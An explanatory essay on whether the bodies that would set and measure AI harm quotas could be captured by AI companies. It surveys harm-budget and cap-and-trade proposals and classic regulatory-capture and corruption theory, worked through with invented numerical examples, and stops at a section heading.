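# Would the bodies that count and cap AI harm be captured by the AI industry?

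## What would an AI harm-accounting body do, and what would its capture mean?

A harm quota is a limit on the harm, or the expected harm, that a firm or a whole industry may cause in a given period. Governments already limit pollution in a similar way. A power company may emit a set number of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and pays if it emits more. In the last few years, researchers have proposed similar limits for artificial intelligence, aimed mostly at the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models. The limits are meant to cover harms ranging from cyberattacks that a model makes easier to deaths from a weapon that it helped somebody build.

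A harm-accounting body is any institution that sets harm quotas, measures harm against them, or does both. It might be a government agency, a licensed private firm, or several organisations that split the work. AI companies would stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from its decisions, and regulators in that position sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture. No complete harm-quota regime for AI exists yet, so nobody can check whether the industry has captured it. The next best approach is to examine each part of the work, identify where the industry could apply pressure, and compare that part with existing institutions.

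### Four jobs

Harm accounting consists of defining the unit of harm, setting the limit, measuring each firm's harm, and penalising any excess. A quota setter defines the unit and sets the limit. A verifier, such as an inspector, auditor or rating agency, measures or checks a firm's harm.

The definition of a unit of harm determines much of how strict the quota is, and reasonable people could defend several definitions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other dangerous industries write their limits, and identifies choices that somebody would have to make for AI. One is the period over which harm is counted. Twelve months fits the business year, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, and that harm would fall outside the window. Another is which causes count. A rule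 that counts only direct effects would include the victims of a criminal who used the model but leave out workers who lost their jobs to it. A third is the baseline. If the unit is the harm that AI adds to what would have happened anyway, somebody has to decide whether "anyway" includes the models that competitors are about to release. If it does, Koessler and colleagues warn, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its rivals to.

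Older industries offer many precedents for the limit itself, but they vary widely. US aviation rules tolerate a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly odds ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a hundred-thousandfold difference, depending on the industry and the country. Most regulators appear to have copied their figure from somebody else. A body setting a quota for AI would have a wide choice of respectable precedents, which would help anyone lobbying for a loose limit.

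Measuring harm is harder still. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two figures for cybercrime. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, in 859,532 complaints. A 2026 estimate puts the worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second figure is global and includes spending on defence, so the two don't cover the same thing, but a body that measured harm by counting complaints would clearly miss most of it. It would also have to work out which of the crimes involved AI.

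Because counts are so poor, and would record a catastrophe only after it happened, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm instead. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success. They do this with and without AI, then subtract to find the harm AI adds. In an invented example, 10,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success produce $200 million of expected harm. If AI raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $360 million, so AI has added $160 million. The inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for cyber risk as illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

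The proposals usually spend only a sentence or two on penalties for exceeding a quota. Penalties deserve more attention, because if the fine is trivial, companies can pay it and keep exceeding the quota.

### What the existing proposals count

Some of the proposals speak of risk and others borrow from carbon markets, and they don't count the same thing.

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the chance of criminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They compare this with two proxies that are easier to measure, a model's capabilities and the amount of computation ("compute") used to train it. They argue that risk is the right quantity to limit, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably, so for now it should inform decisions and help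 companies decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the threshold. They also note that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates and that the uncertainty makes low estimates easier to defend, so regulators might have to make their own estimates.

The word "budget" comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Developers would have a total quantity of risk, measured as probability times severity per unit of time, and could allocate more of it to, say, coding ability and less to something else. Day to day, they would monitor proxies for that risk. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must reach a certain level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.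 If it can't, it must stop development until it can. The budget is therefore set in terms of harm but monitored through test scores, so it relies on experts to judge how the two are related. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the budget through a democratic process. Since none do, they would have developers set and publish their own in the meantime.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, want the budget to run continuously while a system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, and divide the total into separate budgets for the system's data, hardware and models. Nobody observes these risks directly. Monitoring software sees only the AI system's inputs and outputs, compares them with its predictions, and revises its estimates of the three risks. When an estimate is too high, the software restricts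 the corresponding data, hardware or model. Banerjee and Raju prove that the system can stay within budget with a chosen probability if, among other conditions, the estimates are well calibrated. This condition is important because the estimates start from ratings of the components and may improve with records of past incidents, experiments and audits, so whoever supplies those ratings and records can influence the estimates.

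*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a scheme to improve energy efficiency, lower emissions and give small companies a better chance, but it doesn't count AI harm. A governing body would hand out free "AI Allowances", in units of electric power, for running models but not for training them. Each company's allowance is its volume of computation, times a benchmark for power per operation, times an "assistance factor" that the body sets company by company. Efficient companies end up with allowances to sell. In the paper's model, a company without the scheme performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how fast performance improves with more of them. When allowances trade at price b, this falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), whatever the size of the company's own allowance. A larger allowance therefore makes the company richer without changing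 how much it computes, so companies would have good reason to lobby for a higher assistance factor.

Christoph's essay for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a scheme that comes closer to capping harm, though it still caps compute. A regulator would limit the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and trade permits under that cap. Independent evaluations would give each developer a risk multiplier. To use invented numbers, a run of 100 units would need 150 permits at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 80 at 0.8, so a friendly evaluator could nearly halve the number of permits a developer has to buy. Christoph would enforce the cap with random audits and escalating penalties, and concedes that "Compute is not harm". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a bigger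 scheme of the same type, "Plan A" from Larsen and colleagues, in which countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder.

| Proposal | What it counts | Harm or stand-in? | Who would set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm | Harm, by estimate | Regulators ideally; companies can start now |
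| Campos and colleagues | Probability times severity per year | Harm on paper, test scores in practice | Regulators in principle, developers for now |
| Banerjee and Raju | Expected harm from data, hardware and models | Harm, inferred from behaviour | The organisation responsible for the system |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Electric power for running models | Stand-in | A governing body |
| Christoph | Training compute, weighted for risk | Stand-in with a risk judgement on top | A regulator |

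Stand-ins for harm, such as compute and power use, are easier to measure than harm itself. Cloud providers already log compute by the hour, and power meter readings are hard to dispute, whereas an estimate of expected harm rests entirely on judgement. But harm can rise while a stand-in falls, for instance when a developer finds a way to build a more dangerous model with less compute.

None of this is in operation. The nearest thing to a legal unit of harm is in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These figures describe the size of an event and don't give any company an annual allowance. Companies' own limits mostly describe what a model can do, and Anterola and colleagues found them ad hoc and often dependent on internal tests that outsiders can't check. In their comparison,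 Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to expected harm "at severe scale" with no figure attached, OpenAI's lists capabilities, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticises the phrase "meaningful uplift", which is common in thresholds for biological weapons, because it refers to a real danger but couldn't be enforced consistently. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), most organisations don't even systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anterola and colleagues do propose common minimum thresholds, but enforcing them would take an oversight body with audit powers, which governments have yet to set up.

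### What counts as capture

People use the word "capture" for almost any regulation they dislike. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian of economic policy David Moss tried to define it more narrowly. They say regulation is captured when, on paper or in practice, it keeps shifting from the public's interest toward the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The industry might want more regulation, to keep newcomers out, or less of it. They call the weakening kind "corrosive capture" and think it has become the more common worry. Either kind could affect a harm quota. Established AI companies might want permits that start-ups can't get, and every AI company might want its harm to be undercounted.

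Anyone who alleges capture should, on their standard, show three things:

1. A stated account of the public interest, specific enough for critics to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Intentional action by the industry, effective enough that it plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that the industry had a motive, or that it benefited, isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but it records only a prediction by a man with an interest in the outcome.

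This is a high bar, perhaps too high. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and notes that Carpenter and Moss can't name a case that meets it without controversy. Their closest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled US airlines, but they find the proof incomplete even there. They accept that they may miss real cases, and think false accusations are far more common. Wallach objects more strongly that some of the book's own contributors relax the standard. One contributor infers capture from an industry's persistent influence on transport rules without saying what the public interest required, and so can't tell capture from business winning an argument on the merits. That distinction will come up constantly with AI, because the companies know more about their models than anyone else and will sometimes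 be right.

The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests that one workable benchmark is what the legislature intended when it passed the law. That suits a harm quota well if the legislature wrote the number into the statute. If the industry wrote the statute, which Carpenter and Moss also count as capture, this benchmark doesn't help, and a critic needs an outside standard such as a cost-benefit analysis.

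Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regime. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, count capture as weak if a regulation's benefits, minus its costs and the damage from capture, stay above some minimum. If that minimum is zero, a quota with benefits of 50 and costs of 20 is still worth keeping as long as capture does less than 30 in damage. Moss and Carpenter suspect that capture is weak at most in most agencies.

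An industry can also benefit from a regulator's decision by coincidence or through an honest mistake, and from outside this looks like capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open up more of the radio spectrum, and later writers took this as a favour to existing broadcasters. Moss and a co-author checked the record and found that listeners, manufacturers and engineers had all wanted the same decision, and that the broadcasters were split.

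Political control is another. US mine-safety enforcement changes with the party in power and with public anger after accidents. The researchers who showed this describe the lenient periods as pro-business government that voters had chosen. Some staff at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, took bribes and gifts from oil companies. But the agency's preference for production over caution also came from elected legislators and had broad public support. If voters elect a government that promises to speed AI up, and it loosens the quota, the remedy is to elect a different government.

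Lack of money can also produce what looks exactly like deference to companies. Checking a company's risk estimates takes a great deal of effort and expertise, as Koessler and colleagues say, and a body with too few engineers will end up accepting the company's figures. This is capture only if the companies worked to keep the body underfunded. Even a well-funded regulator may have to rely on industry for specialist knowledge, and may favor industry as a result while sincerely trying to serve the public.

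### A firm that complies without changing anything

Suppose a firm's models cause 160 units of harm a year and its quota is 100. A unit could be $1 million of damage, as in the earlier cyber example. Honest accounting would put the firm 60 units over its quota.

Suppose the quota setter adopts a definition that excludes a quarter of the harm, perhaps through a short time window or a narrow rule on causation. That leaves 120 units, and the verifier's meter detects 70% of them, or 84. The firm now complies with 16 units to spare without having changed its models, and it can sell those units if quotas are tradable.

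The narrow definition corrupts the unit, and the weak meter corrupts the measurement of use. The limit is still 100, and the penalty never applies. The definition alone would leave the official count at 120 units and the meter alone would leave it at 112, both over the quota. Together they count only 52.5% of the true harm, so the firm could cause about 190 units before its official count reached 100.

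The error in the measurement doesn't have to be obvious, either. In the earlier cyber calculation, lowering the success rate with AI from 3% to 2.6% cuts the harm that AI adds from $160 million to $112 million, which is 70% of the true figure. Few outsiders would notice a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a technical annex, and fewer could say it was wrong.

Lobbyists could get the same result by having the limit set at 160, or by having the fine for excess harm set below the cost of preventing 60 units of it. These methods are easier to spot, because newspapers can print the limit and the fine, and somebody has to defend the change in public. That visibility gives only some protection, since the EU's carbon market started with too many permits even though the number was public.

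The figures alone can't show whether the industry captured this body. A low count is an error if the meter reads 70% because no better one exists. It is political control if the legislature excluded a quarter of the harms because it had promised voters faster growth, and capture if the firm knew that its preferred test read low, pressed the verifier to adopt it, and succeeded. An investigator would need the emails, drafts and meeting records, along with a second measurement from someone the firm doesn't pay.

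If this is capture, it is strong capture, because the firm causes 160 units of harm with the quota and would have caused 160 without it, so the public pays for a harm-accounting body that prevents no harm. If the firm had been causing 200 units before the quota arrived, the quota would still have forced it down to about 190, even with the same bent definition and weak meter. If preventing those 10 units were worth more than the body costs to run, the capture would be weak, and abolishing the quota would make matters worse.

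## Why do economists expect regulation to favour the regulated?

The firm in that example had an obvious motive to seek a narrow definition and weak measurement. Why it would succeed is less obvious, because a quota distorted in the firm's favour hurts the public, who have nearly all the votes.

Political scientists noticed in the 1950s that votes often don't decide whom regulation favours. The best-known account, Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), describes a life cycle of regulatory agencies. Public anger at an industry builds for years before it produces a law. The young agency is keen but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court. Then the public assumes that the law has solved the problem and loses interest. Short of allies, the agency learns to get along with the companies it deals with every day, and by old age it mostly protects them.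 As Alan Altshuler points out, economists offered an explanation a couple of decades after political scientists had described the pattern.

Economists' explanation starts with who has enough at stake to organise. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups with small individual stakes organise badly. Most members don't help, because they enjoy the result either way. Small groups with large stakes have much less trouble. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) gives figures for US peanut policy. Between 1982 and 1987, quotas, import restrictions and price supports moved an average of $255 million a year from consumers to peanut farmers, and wasted another $34 million. That cost each consumer $1.23 a year and earned each farmer $11,100. It wasn't worth a consumer's afternoon to read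 about peanut quotas, even if doing so would have got them repealed.

AI harm could easily split the same way. In the invented cyber example from earlier, AI adds $160 million of expected harm a year, or about 50 cents for each of 330 million Americans. If preventing it would cost four developers $100 million a year in total, each has $25 million a year at stake in the quota. The 50 cents is an average, and a few people will lose their savings while most lose nothing. But the victims don't know in advance who they are, so they can't organise until after the harm is done.

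### What an industry asks for

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. An industry offers politicians votes and resources, such as campaign donations, fundraising and jobs for party workers, in exchange for favourable regulation. Politicians agree because a representative who turns down ten large industries makes a determined enemy of each, and no bloc of voters will reward opposition to oil quotas, farm subsidies and surplus navy shipyards all at once. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

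Stigler listed four things that an industry might ask for: cash, control over the entry of rivals, curbs on substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers), and help with fixing prices. Cash is usually not the best choice, because it attracts new firms that take a share. His example was the US limit on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned that refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they hadn't had to split it with every new refinery. Control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Between 1944 and 1959, US truckers filed about 43,000 applications for new interstate licences, but the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 to 15,923.

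Stigler didn't think industries get everything they ask for. Procedure causes costly delays, outsiders force their way into the process, and small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refiners won import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest won only 3.8%. The political weight of small firms may matter less for frontier AI, where there are so few firms.

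Stigler's statistical evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railroads ran longer hauls and so competed less with trucks. It looks as if farmers and railroads got the rules they wanted. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, cite Daniel Carpenter's alternative explanation that rail hauls were longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. A state that cared only about safety might therefore have written the same rules. Stigler also tried to predict when states began to license 11 occupations, but more than half of his estimates weren't statistically significant.

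In one of his weaker comparisons, Stigler found that states were less likely to license occupations whose members work mainly for businesses. He thought this was because businesses have a reason to resist licensing and the means to do it. If the same holds for AI, a harm quota is likely to be tighter for harms that fall on organised victims. Banks and insurers, which pay for a good deal of cybercrime, could hire economists to dispute the developers' numbers, but people who each lose a little money to better-written scams could not.

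### Why nobody gets everything

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, turned the argument into a formal model in 1976. The regulator in it wants political support, S, which depends on the price consumers pay, p, and the industry's profit, π. Support falls when the price rises and grows when profit rises. Profit itself depends on the price, π = f(p), and climbs until the price reaches the level a monopolist would choose. The regulator picks the price that maximises S(p, f(p)), which requires

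S_π × f′(p) = −S_p

where S_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, S_p is the (negative) effect of a higher price on support, and f′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. So the regulator keeps raising the price until the support gained from the industry only just covers the support lost among consumers.

At the monopoly price, the industry's profit is at its peak, so the last cent of the price adds almost nothing to profit but still annoys consumers. At the competitive price, the industry makes no profit, and a small increase will normally gain the regulator more support than it loses. The regulator therefore sets a price between the two.

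The same condition works for a harm quota if permitted harm takes the place of price. Suppose an industry would cause 160 units of harm with no limit, and that permission for one more unit is worth $1,000 × (160 − h) to it when the quota is h. The 100th unit is then worth $60,000 and the 160th is worth nothing. If an extra unit of harm loses the regulator as much support as $60,000 of industry profit would gain, the regulator sets the quota at 100. If half of the public's anger fades, as Bernstein would expect, the figure drops to $30,000 and the quota rises to 130. The quota stays below 160 as long as anyone objects to the harm, because the last few units are worth very little to the industry.

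But voters can react only to the harm they hear about. A regulator that also controls how harm is measured could please both voters and the industry by reporting less harm without reducing it, and Peltzman's logic implies that it would have a strong incentive to do so.

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) focuses on the contest between groups and gives a larger role to deadweight cost, the amount by which the losers' losses exceed the winners' gains, such as the $34 million in the peanut programme. As this waste grows, the payers have more reason to fight a policy and the recipients gain less from lobbying for it. Policies that reduce waste therefore have an advantage, including those that correct real market failures. This makes Becker's theory more hopeful than Stigler's. If AI harm costs the public ten times what it would cost developers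 to prevent, the people who would gain from a strict quota have ten times as much at stake as the developers, and some of them may find it worth organising.

Few studies have tested Becker's theory. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied interest-group pressure over additions to the US endangered species list. Groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but she found no evidence that they also responded to pressure from the other side. This counts against expecting consumer groups to apply more pressure automatically when AI companies do.

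### When incumbents want a strict limit

So far the industry has wanted a loose quota. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in 1975 why it might prefer a strict one. Their question was why governments so often limit the quantity of pollution when most economists recommend taxing it, and their answer, in Gary Yohe's summary, was that polluters prefer the limits and have the political means to get them. Keohane and colleagues set out the mechanism. Competition has driven an industry's profits to zero. A limit on pollution forces every firm to produce less, the product becomes scarce, and its price rises above the cost of making it. The firms now earn a profit that they couldn't have arranged among themselves without breaking antitrust law. It lasts until new firms enter, so it lasts longest where the rules keep them out. (Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters’ Profits and Political Response*,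 found an error in the paper, but in a separate part about consumers.)

Suppose two incumbent AI companies sell a service that costs $10 per unit to provide, and each unit causes one unit of harm. Customers buy 160 units minus the price in dollars. The companies undercut each other until the price is $10, so they sell 150 units between them and make no profit. A government then caps harm at 100 units and gives each company 50 free permits. With only 100 units for sale, the price rises to $60, which is $50 above cost.

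| Policy | Harm | Price | Profit of each incumbent | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150 | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 free permits | 100 | $60 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Charge of $50 per unit of harm | 100 | $60 | $0 | $5,000 |

The charge and the free permits cut harm by the same amount, but the incumbents would lobby hard for the permits, which they would prefer even to having no limit.

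Now suppose a newcomer has a safer model that provides the same service at the same cost with half the harm. It has no permits, so it tries to buy ten from one of the incumbents, which would let it sell 20 units. Total sales would rise to 110, and the price would fall to $50, leaving a margin of $40 a unit. The newcomer would make $800, while the seller would make $1,600 on its remaining 40 units, $900 less than before. No price for the permits suits both companies, because the seller would lose more than the newcomer would gain, and trading a different number of permits doesn't help. The safer company stays out, even though letting it in would give customers more service for the same amount of harm.

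This result depends on having so few permit holders. If a thousand small firms held the permits, none would worry about the market price, and the newcomer could buy as many as it liked. An auction would let the newcomer bid from the start, although incumbents might overbid to keep it out. The auction would also move much of the windfall to the treasury. Among the proposals described earlier, Bornstein and Bedi would hand out allowances free, and the "Plan A" scheme would sell permits to the highest bidder. If Buchanan and Tullock were right, existing developers should much prefer free allowances.

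Some companies have behaved this way. When the US government restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, large producers such as DuPont supported free tradable permits and opposed an auction. In 1986 the large airlines, which already held most of the take-off and landing slots at the busiest US airports, wanted to keep them when slots became tradable, while growing airlines such as People Express wanted an auction or a lottery. Companies also compete with each other for free permits. *Lobbying for Emissions Allowances* measures influence by campaign donations and finds that power companies' shareholder interests affected who received the free permits in the US acid rain programme.

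Other evidence goes against the theory. One study of stock prices found that US limits on cotton dust in factories raised the value of cotton producers, as the theory would suggest, but a more comprehensive study reached the opposite conclusion. Legislators with a paper mill in their district voted against water pollution controls whether or not the controls would have given the mill an advantage over its competitors. Keohane and colleagues, who report these findings, call the theoretical arguments strong but say that nobody has conclusively verified them.

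Capture of a harm quota could therefore produce a limit that is too loose, or one that is tight and closed to newcomers. If permits are tradable, their price is a quick check. Permits that sell for almost nothing suggest that the quota exceeds what the companies needed, or that much of the harm goes uncounted. A high price means that the limit constrains the harm that is counted. It then matters who holds the permits, whether newcomers can get any, and whether the incumbents' profits rose when the quota arrived. A second, independent measurement of harm would show whether the limit also constrains actual harm.

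However, a shortage of newcomers doesn't prove that anybody intended it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), from the Conversable Economist blog, gives US drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules as examples of regulation that may well do some good but that large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. B. Peter Pashigian's 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, found that environmental rules had reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. To show capture, an investigator would have to look at what the incumbents asked for. A campaign to deny permits to safer newcomers would be much better evidence than opposition to an auction, since every company likes free permits.

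The public might still be better off with the rigged quota. In the example, it costs customers $6,250, of which $5,000 goes to the incumbents as profit, and it prevents 50 units of harm. If each unit does more than $125 of damage, the quota is worth having even if the incumbents' profits count for nothing. On Carpenter and Moss's scale, that would be weak capture.

### How well the theory has held up

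Stigler's theory soon ran into trouble. He had pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had let in no new major airlines since 1938. Within about a decade of his article, the US government had opened airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas to more competition. Meanwhile, Congress was passing consumer and environmental laws that industry had fought. By 1981, Peltzman admitted in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation* that work in the field might outgrow theories that had seemed adequate "just yesterday".

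He had seen some of this from the inside, as he recounts in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, called everyone to a meeting and explained that most members of Congress had a few truckers and a Teamsters union branch in their district. That ended the plan, as Stigler would have predicted. But as president in 1975, Ford asked for a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within another few years everything on the committee's list was law.

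Peltzman thinks the old system had become too expensive to keep. The railroads were going bankrupt, Congress was paying billions to cover their losses, and inflation made lower freight prices attractive to politicians. This explanation fits Becker's point about waste quite well, but it fits trucking less well, because truckers and their unions were still profiting from regulation and lost anyway. According to McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation*, Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk agreed that industry had captured the agencies, but gave much of the credit for ending this to politicians who held hearings and embarrassed the regulators, and to reformers like the economist Alfred Kahn, who took over the Civil Aeronautics Board. If they are right, publicity can sometimes beat a well-organised industry. A harm-accounting body that had to publish its methods and data would give such politicians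 more evidence to use.

The new environmental laws are easier for defenders of the theory to explain, since Peltzman and Becker both allow for more than one organised group. Scattered citizens can gain an organised advocate if somebody builds a career or an institution on representing them. The Environmental Defense Fund, for instance, built its reputation partly by supporting the acid rain permits that many other green groups disliked. But this reply makes the theory harder to test. Unless somebody measures each side's influence beforehand, any outcome can be explained by saying that the winner had more. Peltzman conceded in 2021 that economists still have no good theory of when regulation begins and ends.

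He defends a narrower claim. Industries often resist new regulation, and often fail to stop it, but once an agency exists they usually play a large part in what it does. Carrigan and Coglianese are also charitable to Stigler, who wrote in the same article that large industries don't always get what they want. For AI, the narrower claim is more plausible than the idea that companies would invent a harm quota for their own benefit. They might well oppose the quota, lose, and then spend years working on the definitions and test methods after press attention has faded. Free permits would make this worse. Gordon Tullock observed in *Achieving Deregulation* that people who stand to lose from a reform will resist it loudly unless compensated, and companies that had built their plans around free permits would expect a lot of compensation.

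Stigler's and Peltzman's models also leave out the regulator's dependence on companies for information, which matters a great deal for AI. Their regulators can see the prices and licences they control, and choose to favour the industry because they benefit from it. A body counting AI harm would often depend on the companies to tell it how much harm there was. Later models of capture, which Dal Bó (2006) reviews in *Regulatory Capture*, assume that the regulator knows less than the firm.

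## How can a firm win over the body that measures it?

Suppose a government pays an inspector a fixed salary to count the harm that a company causes. The inspector's pay doesn't depend on the count, but a low count may be worth a lot of money to the company. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) builds a theory of supervision around this problem. In its main example, a factory engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the owner could see every favour the two exchanged, a flat salary would be enough to get honest reports. If they can exchange favours in secret, the engineer and the worker do best by under-reporting the faults and sharing the gain, and in the worst case the owner learns nothing.

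Most of these favours aren't cash, and no court will enforce them, so they depend on trust between the two sides. People who work together for years find it easier to keep a quiet bargain. Tirole thinks this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants, move civil servants between posts, and run on impersonal rules.

### The price of an honest report

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to regulation. Their model has three levels: a government that sets the terms but lacks the time to study the firm, an agency that does study it, and the firm. The firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which from the start. A low-cost firm wants to pass for a high-cost one, because the government would then pay it more than it needs. This gain is called an information rent, because the firm earns it by knowing something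 its regulator doesn't.

The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can't fake proof, but it can hide what it found and report that the search failed. Hiding helps the firm only when the proof shows low costs. The firm would lose a rent of R if the agency revealed that proof, so it would spend up to R to keep the agency quiet.

Side payments lose value on the way. An expensive dinner is worth less to an official than it costs the firm, both sides risk prosecution, and most officials have some sense of duty. Say that the firm must spend 1 + c dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The most that the agency can receive for its silence is then R/(1 + c). If s is the extra reward that the government gives for producing the proof, the agency reports honestly when

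s ≥ R / (1 + c)

The same condition applies to a harm quota. Suppose a firm is 40 units over its limit and the penalty is $1 million a unit. A verifier that doesn't report the excess would save the firm $40 million. If half of any side payment is lost before it reaches the verifier, c is 1, and the verifier can receive at most $20 million. To prevent such a deal, reporting honestly has to be worth at least $20 million to the verifier.

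Few governments would pay an inspector $20 million for one report. They could instead use gift bans, disclosure rules and prison sentences to reduce what the inspector gains from each dollar a firm spends on favours. If the inspector gained only one dollar for every 20 spent, honesty would need to be worth just $2 million.

A government could also reduce what the firm gains by winning over the body that measures it, which is the response Laffont and Tirole emphasise. In their model, the government moves the firm toward a cost-plus contract, which reimburses most of what the firm spends. The firm then has less reason to cut its costs, but a low-cost firm also gains less by pretending its costs are high. For a harm quota, this would mean a smaller penalty. If a government could make honesty worth only $10 million to the measuring body, and half of each side payment were still lost, it couldn't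 safely charge the same firm more than $500,000 a unit, even if each unit did $1 million of damage.

Nobody in this model ends up paying a bribe, but the public still bears the cost of the agency's rewards and the weaker incentives. A regulator without scandals may therefore still be expensive.

The model also predicts which groups can influence an agency. The agency's power lies in what it can hide from the government, so a group can exploit that power only if the group gains from the government's ignorance. It gains most where the government knows least compared with the firm. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a firm that must install equipment to reduce its pollution. A well-informed government would order more clean-up, so environmentalists want the agency to report what it knows. Victims of AI harm would be in the same position. This weakens Becker's hope that opposing groups will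 balance each other, at least inside the agency, though victims can still go to court or to the newspapers.

### When a higher penalty backfires

A higher penalty gives the firm more reason both to prevent harm and to corrupt the body that measures it. Suppose the firm could prevent 25 of its 40 excess units for $1.2 million each, while the other 15 would cost more than $2 million each. If the penalty is $1 million per unit, the firm prevents none and pays $40 million in penalties. If it is $2 million, the firm spends $30 million to prevent 25 units and pays $30 million in penalties on the rest.

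| | Penalty of $1 million a unit | Penalty of $2 million a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Excess units with an honest verifier | 40 | 15 |
| Total cost to the firm | $40 million | $60 million |
| Most the verifier could receive for silence | $20 million | $30 million |
| Excess units if honesty is worth $25 million to the verifier | 40 | 40 |

At the lower penalty, the firm can't offer enough to corrupt this verifier. At the higher one it can, so it arranges a year's silence in advance and does nothing to prevent harm. Doubling the penalty therefore loses the government $40 million in revenue without reducing harm. To benefit from the higher penalty, the government would have to make honesty worth at least $30 million to the verifier.

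Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, reach a less pessimistic result: a higher fine still deters more when officers take bribes, because the bribe rises with the fine. In their basic model, offenders always bribe the officers who catch them, and the bribe is a fixed share of the fine. In one example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of being caught is 11%, so the expected penalty is $1,100. If bribes are 70% of the fine and officers also extort money from innocent people, the deterrent falls to $539. Extortion weakens deterrence because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law.

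The two results differ because these offenders pay for each violation, while the firm in the table pays once for a full year of silence and nothing more for extra harm. A developer and a verifier who work together continuously could more easily reach the second kind of arrangement.

Punishing corruption more severely can backfire too. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied how to pay a corruptible pollution inspector and found that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution, because the hope of a bribe gives the inspector some reason to look for violations. They call bribery an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and conclude that society should wipe out corruption, but an honest inspector needs some other reason to look hard.

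### How much of this carries over to AI

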